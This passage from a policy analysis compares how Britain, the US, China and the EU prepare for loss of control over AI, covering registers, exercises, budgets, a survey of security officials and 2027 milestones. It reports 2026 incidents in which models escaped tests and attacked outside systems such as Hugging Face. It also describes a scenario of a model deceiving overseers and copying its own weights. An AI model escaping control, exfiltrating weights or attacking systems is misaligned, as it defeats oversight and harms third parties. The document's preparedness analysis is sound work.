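China's Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, leads much of this work. China has published no budget or exercise specifically for loss of control over AI. That is weaker evidence of inaction than it would be in Britain, because Chinese officials publish much less about their security planning.

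The European Union has gone furthest in law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The code of practice that explains how to comply names loss of control as one of four such risks. It also gives developers two days to file a first report on a serious disruption to essential infrastructure and five days for a serious security breach, which can include a model copying its own weights out of the company.

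Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties, and it can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Neither Britain nor the Super Intelligence Force has a comparable power created for this purpose. The Commission has also offered about €9 million in contracts for technical help with AI safety, including work on loss of control.

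European law treats loss of control over AI as a product defect that companies must prevent and report. The AI Office supervises the market and has no emergency teams. The 27 member states are still mostly responsible for handling disasters, and the Union coordinates help among them. If a model escaped from a European data centre, the AI Act specifies whom the developer must notify and by when, but not who should then respond.

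The table below covers only loss of control, so a government can do badly in it while preparing well for cyberattacks that use AI. "Unknown" means no public document settles the matter.

| | Listed | Assessed | Owned | Rehearsed | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | partly: in a departmental register, but not the national one | unknown: scenarios exist but are unpublished | unsettled: two bodies are planning the response, with no lead department named | none announced; scenario of the 2027 defence exercise is secret | partly: £66 million a year for testing and research; response budget unknown |
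| United States | yes, in voluntary guidance | partly: RAND covered AI in 2024; science advisers' report to come | partly: the Force handles policy and reports; nobody named to command a response | partly: two exercises in 2024, mainly on attacks | partly: small budget at NIST; NSA's is secret |
| China | partly: AI security in the national emergency plan, loss of control in guidance | unknown | partly: the Cyberspace Administration leads on regulation; command of a response unknown | unknown | unknown |
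| European Union | yes, as a risk that companies must manage | partly: companies must assess their own models | partly: the AI Office supervises companies; member states handle emergencies | unknown | partly: about €9 million in contracts, shared with other AI risks |

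## What the histories suggest about the timing of AI planning

Britain and the United States have named AI loss of control as a danger and paid for research on it. Neither has publicly put anyone in command of a response, announced an exercise on it or published a budget for responding. The three older threats all went through a similar stage, which suggests an argument about what will happen next:

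1. Before a government put anyone in charge of responding to computer attack, asteroid impact or biological attack, the threat had respected experts warning of it, advocates who could reach officials, and an event that officials took as evidence.
2. AI loss of control now has all three.
3. A threat that has all three goes on to get an owner with authority to respond, exercises and a budget.
4. Therefore AI loss of control will probably get them too.

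### How well the premises hold

The first premise fits the histories, but all three threats also needed an organisation able and willing to take the job. The Pentagon could set up a task force for its own networks, and the Public Health Service already dealt with medical emergencies. But NASA saw the asteroid search as a distraction from science, and its office opened 27 years after the event that first got Congress's attention. AI looks more like the two faster cases, because several agencies already do related work and seem willing to do more.

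The evidence for the second premise became much stronger in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma et al., 2026) lists what followed in just over two weeks. Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, Britain's AI Security Institute reported one, and *WIRED* reported that a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot had also escaped. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that they might lose the ability to understand or control what they were building.

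None of these incidents showed that people had permanently lost control of an AI, but the events that prompted officials to act in the past also fell short of what people feared. So the second premise is true as a claim about what gets officials to act, but we can infer little from it about how likely an irreversible loss of control is.

The third premise is the weakest. Nobody has counted the threats that had experts, advocates and a triggering event but never became official planning categories, so the success rate is unknown. The three successes are also little use for forecasting, because the wait from triggering event to named office was three months for biological attack, 18 months for computer attack and 27 years for asteroids. Counting from 21 July 2026, those intervals end in October 2026, January 2028 and 2053.

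President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force, about eleven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. That looks as quick as the biological case, but the Force makes policy and collects reports, and nobody has given it command of a response. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. These are sensible groups to consult on policy, but most of them could not help shut down a runaway agent.

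Large budgets usually took longer. The first came 8 years after the first serious warning for biological attack, 33 years after for asteroids and 43 years after for computer attack. If the first serious warning about AI came in 2023, when the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described how AI systems might escape human control, the same intervals would put the first large AI budget in 2031, 2056 or 2066.

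The histories also don't show which missing piece will come first, since the order varied. But officials acted fastest on proof that they were unprepared, which suggests that an exercise is a good place to start. It would be inexpensive and would quickly show them whether anyone knows who is in charge.

### What American security officials expect

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 people to find out how seriously security officials take the danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published the survey in September 2026. Of the respondents, 87 percent were serving or had served in the US government, and the rest were mostly academics and technical specialists. Those with government experience had a median of ten years of it, and some had been generals or under secretaries.

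The survey's respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents answered 10 percent or higher. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent.

The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), misreported this result. It stated that 33 percent of respondents expected to lose control, when half of them put the chance at a third or more. It also described the scenario as having "no way to regain" control, but the report's own summary of the question doesn't include that condition.

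According to the same press release, 40 percent of respondents saw at least a 5 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050, so most saw a smaller chance. It seems more likely that many respondents had in mind something milder and easier to reverse than a permanent loss of control, though someone could consistently expect people to lose control of AI for good without expecting mass deaths.

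IST gave most prominence to the finding that 61 percent rated the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That was 34 of the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, and fewer than a third of the full sample. The foreword describes them as "a majority of respondents". Nine of the 34 put the risk in the same range as their limit, not above it.

The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. IST invited 350 people, found through its professional networks and their suggestions, and offered $150 to those who finished the survey. More than 93 percent of respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey, campaigns against building superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The answers therefore do not represent the views of American security officials in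 general.

The survey's other answers are more useful to planners. Asked about the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, 48 percent chose laws and regulations, and 38 percent chose coordination between government and companies. Respondents split evenly, at 39 percent each, on whether reliable warning signs would come before AI that matches people in every field. In written comments, one respondent complained, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," and some said that officials had no process for turning a warning sign into a decision.

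Forty-two people completed the cybersecurity part of the survey. Only 26 percent of them thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect that an agent had exceeded its limits, step in and restore safe behaviour. Another 48 percent said it depended entirely on how people had built the system. That is a reason to prepare early, because an emergency team cannot redesign an agent during an incident.

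The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so its results are a baseline. If IST asked the same people the same questions again, it could measure how much the incidents changed their minds, which historians could never do for Eligible Receiver or the Tokyo attack.

### What a 2024 paper asked for

Two years before these incidents, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to an AI emergency in three scenarios: loss of control, theft of a powerful model by a foreign power, and use of a public model to make biological weapons.

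In the first scenario, a company's AI already makes its research two or three times faster, and the next version makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest the new version is nearly able to deceive its overseers and may soon be able to escape. The company uses it anyway because it fears a less careful rival will develop a similar system first. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. Security officials have heard of the danger but treat it as less urgent than threats such as China and AI-enabled weapons.

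The incidents of 2026 were much less dramatic. Models broke out during tests and attacked outside systems, and nobody needed a sudden leap in capability to explain it. Wasil and colleagues said that their scenarios were only illustrations, and their practical advice holds up better than the story. They made ten recommendations, and these six bear most directly on a response:

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026, from public documents |
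|---|---|
| A hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency | partly adopted: the Force is building a system for companies to report incidents |
| Auditors stationed inside AI companies, like resident inspectors at nuclear plants | no sign of adoption |
| An AI emergency preparedness unit | partly adopted: the Force coordinates policy but has no response team |
| Response plans with agreed triggers | partly adopted: voluntary guidance for companies, but no public government plan |
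| Regular drills | partly adopted: two exercises in 2024, mainly about attackers |
| A clear division of responsibilities | partly adopted: companies know where to report, but nobody has command |

Another recommendation was to protect the weights of powerful models from theft. President Trump told agencies in a June 2026 memorandum to guard advanced models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

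Officials have therefore taken up parts of several proposals, mostly the parts that cost little and impose no legal requirements on companies. The similarity between the proposals and what officials did does not show that officials got the ideas from Wasil and colleagues, who had borrowed many of them from nuclear safety, aviation and pandemic planning. But the paper fits the pattern in the earlier histories, where specialists worked out proposals before an event made officials want them.

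### Where the comparison weakens

Companies hold most of the evidence about AI. The company that built an agent usually keeps its records and employs most of the people who can interpret them. In the earlier cases, the Pentagon owned the networks that the NSA attacked in 1997, and NASA paid for the telescopes that found asteroids. Several of the officials in IST's survey worried that the government depended on companies for technical judgement and had no way to check it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), almost all the foreign policy experts agreed that governments were failing to keep pace and that AI companies were gaining power relative to the public sector.

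Outside evaluators can narrow this gap. The policy writer Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, got the job of evaluating what went wrong at OpenAI in the Hugging Face incident. He also mentions a popular comparison with the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can demand evidence but does not regulate. An AI version would give officials their own account of an incident without hundreds of government specialists.

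Speed is a second difference. In the visa and Medicare cases, most of the delay came from noticing what had happened and telling the government. A response team that can act within an hour is little use if the company takes five weeks to find the incident. Better monitoring and quicker reports would have helped more than a faster response team, and officials can ask for both before they have settled who commands the response. A faster incident might not leave time for people to notice, report and respond, so engineers would have to build the first response, such as an automatic shutdown, into the system beforehand.

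AI also differs from asteroids in that governments want it. The June memorandum was mainly meant to speed up the use of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Pentagon said in its January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An office that planned for loss of control might have to recommend slowing a programme that the president wants to accelerate.

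The NSA is a partial precedent for an agency that wants a technology and still prepares for its dangers. It hesitated to repair flaws in common equipment because its own spies used them, yet it did more than anyone to prove that American networks were vulnerable. But a security agency will find it much easier to discuss foreign theft of a model than a fault in a model it has bought.

### Companies planning for the day after

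AI companies have themselves begun preparing for a catastrophe. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi 2026), an Axios report of 9 October, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately working through how the public and politicians would react. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

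According to Curi, the planning focuses mainly on briefing members of Congress. Executives know regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to influence the laws politicians will turn to afterwards. They assume Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly and would struggle to do so, because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download capable models. Some ideas, such as a bill to require a "kill switch" on advanced AI, have support in both parties, although experts doubt anyone could turn off every system.

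In Kingdon's terms, the companies are preparing their proposals before the policy window opens. This is ordinary lobbying, and someone has to explain the technology to Congress. But the organisations with the most to lose from strict rules may also have the most complete plan when legislators want one. Independent researchers and civil servants would need their own drafts by then.

Curi's sources are mostly anonymous. Her report covers political planning, so it does not show that companies neglect technical planning. OpenAI told her that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. The insiders' forecast also deserves some caution because nobody defined a "major event". Such an event may be a criminal using AI to attack a bank, which is misuse rather than loss of control.

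### Objections to treating AI as a security threat

#### Does speculation displace ordinary safety?

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe distracts from safety standards that engineers already know how to apply. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), a paper from AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, begins with the Cold War, when the first risk analyses of nuclear systems helped to settle how much danger society would accept. Engineers still judge defence and other safety-critical systems against thresholds for acceptable risk. Governments have not agreed on any for AI, and the paper objects that technologists have decided for themselves how much harm to human life is acceptable, when the public should decide. On this view, speculation about extreme risks and an arms race helps unproven systems enter military use under weaker standards than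 other equipment must meet.

IST's survey supports part of this complaint. When asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI, 35 percent of respondents said less than 1 percent, 12 percent said 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to answer. If people who work on the subject disagree this much, there is no accepted threshold.

In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 2026), Biddle argues that the technology industry was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger involving military AI and two nuclear powers.

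Planning for speculative threats can take attention away from current problems, as it did in American disease research after 2001. An office for loss of control of AI could repeat this if it spent its time on human extinction while AI agents were sending false tips to the police.

But the two kinds of safety overlap more than the objection implies. Most of the American guidance on control incidents is ordinary security, such as limiting an agent's access and keeping good records, which would help against both small and large failures. The subject is also no longer entirely speculative, because models have repeatedly gone beyond their limits and acted on real systems, although an irreversible loss of control still is.

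Wasil and colleagues argued that a threat needs to be plausible, not certain, to justify planning for it. British officials use this standard to choose their worst-case scenarios, but it is a low one and doesn't determine how much to spend. A reasonable compromise is to first fund measures that also prevent ordinary failures. Officials could then ask for separate evidence before funding measures that are useful only in an extreme case.

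#### Do predictions of securitisation come true by themselves?

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* made a different objection in spring 2025. Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean any shift of decisions about AI from civilian and commercial hands to national security agencies. At the time, he saw little sign of this in the United States. Defence contracts for AI were small, and private investors were already paying for the technology. Yet many people wrote as if the shift was certain.

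He thought established AI companies could use close ties with the government to keep out new competitors, defence contractors could win business, and safety advocates could reach Republicans who disliked regulating commerce. Others then adjusted their proposals to fit the future they expected, which helped bring it about.

Leicht expected secrecy to shut out independent experts and the public, since officials could always say that critics had not seen the classified evidence. He thought military competition might increase the risk of war and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. He also thought the change would be irreversible.

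By the summer of 2026 Leicht had come to expect securitisation himself. In his later essay he describes officials delaying the release of an OpenAI model and using export controls to take an Anthropic model off the market, without clear legal authority over such releases. He now thinks the security risks are real and the politics too strong to resist. He wants to divide the power more widely instead, by keeping civilian agencies involved, passing a modest law soon and giving outside evaluators a formal role.

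His change of mind fits both explanations, since either a self-fulfilling prophecy or a real danger would lead to securitisation. The details he gives at least partly favour a real danger. He traces one of the decisive interventions to the treasury secretary, whom small banks had alarmed about cyberattacks, rather than to anyone's prediction about superintelligence. But predictions may have determined which officials the banks' complaints reached and what those officials thought they could do about them.

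The histories are evidence against the claim that securitisation cannot be undone. The NSA received authority over civilian computers in 1984, but Congress later took much of it away, and presidents have repeatedly closed White House biosecurity offices. Secrecy is harder to reverse. For example, the Pentagon kept Ware's harmless report classified for nine years.

A government can also plan for an emergency without securitising it. Britain has a body responsible for flood planning, holds exercises and sets a budget, and hardly any of this is secret. Public planning could reduce the pressure for exceptional measures, because officials with no plan are likely to take whatever powers they can get. Leicht cites the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress rushed through after the September 2001 attacks. The risk he describes is greatest if an intelligence agency is in charge of the plan,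 and the director of national intelligence chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

### A separate office, absorption or a lapse

Governments could give AI loss of control its own office, make it part of planning for computer attacks, or leave it in written plans until officials forget about it.

Over the next year or two, AI threats will most likely be absorbed into existing cybersecurity planning. The best-known incidents of 2026 were computer break-ins, and the agencies that handle those already have watch centres, legal powers and exercises. British ministers are looking at a computer security bill, and one of the two bodies planning Britain's response is the National Cyber Security Centre. The officials in IST's survey would probably approve, since 72 percent ranked deliberate misuse among their top three AI threats, while 39 percent included people gradually handing decisions over to AI.

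This would work well if an agent broke into a hospital's network, but less well if there were no break-in, as when a model submits false forms through a public website. Computer security teams also look for an intruder they can lock out, but a misbehaving agent may be using access its operator gave it, and a slow loss of oversight would never set off an alarm.

A small AI unit inside a computer security agency could fix some of this. The Pentagon did something similar in 1998, when it put its new task force next to the agency that ran its networks but gave the commander a separate line of authority. The task force grew into Cyber Command over twelve years.

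A fully separate office would need a law, a determined president or a disaster. Wasil and colleagues cited the White House pandemic office as an example of what an office for emergencies can do, but it lost most of its staff within two years of opening. The AI centre at NIST, the standards institute, also seemed likely to close. Leicht credits its "unlikely return" to the quality of its work.

The category could also lapse. The 1984 computer security directive dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years, and agencies still have official duties on electromagnetic pulse but do little to carry them out. The Super Intelligence Force depends on the president's interest, and its rules depend on companies' goodwill. Frequent incidents make complete neglect less likely than it was for asteroids, but if officials receive hundreds of reports of minor misbehaviour and nothing terrible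 follows, they may come to treat control incidents as routine.

### Dates to watch

Several decisions in 2027 should show which way planning is going:

- Early February: the White House's budget request for fiscal 2028 is due, though these requests often arrive late. Money for responders, and not only for testing, would be the clearest sign of serious planning.
- 12 February: the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out. The Force could name someone to command a response and make companies report incidents. If it only asks for more reports and pledges, a lapse becomes more likely.
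- April to October: the period in which Curi's insiders expect a major event. If October passes quietly, their next forecast deserves less weight.
- During the year: British ministers may publish changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. A duty on AI developers to report control incidents would matter more than a mention of loss of control. Britain's next departmental budgets will show whether any money goes to response as well as to testing and research.
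- During the year: Britain holds its large defence exercise and starts applying the results of its review of the risk register. Either could give AI loss of control its first public scenario.
- 31 December: the Pentagon's committee on future AI closes. If nobody takes over its work, the armed forces will have no body that Congress has told to think about AI more capable than today's.
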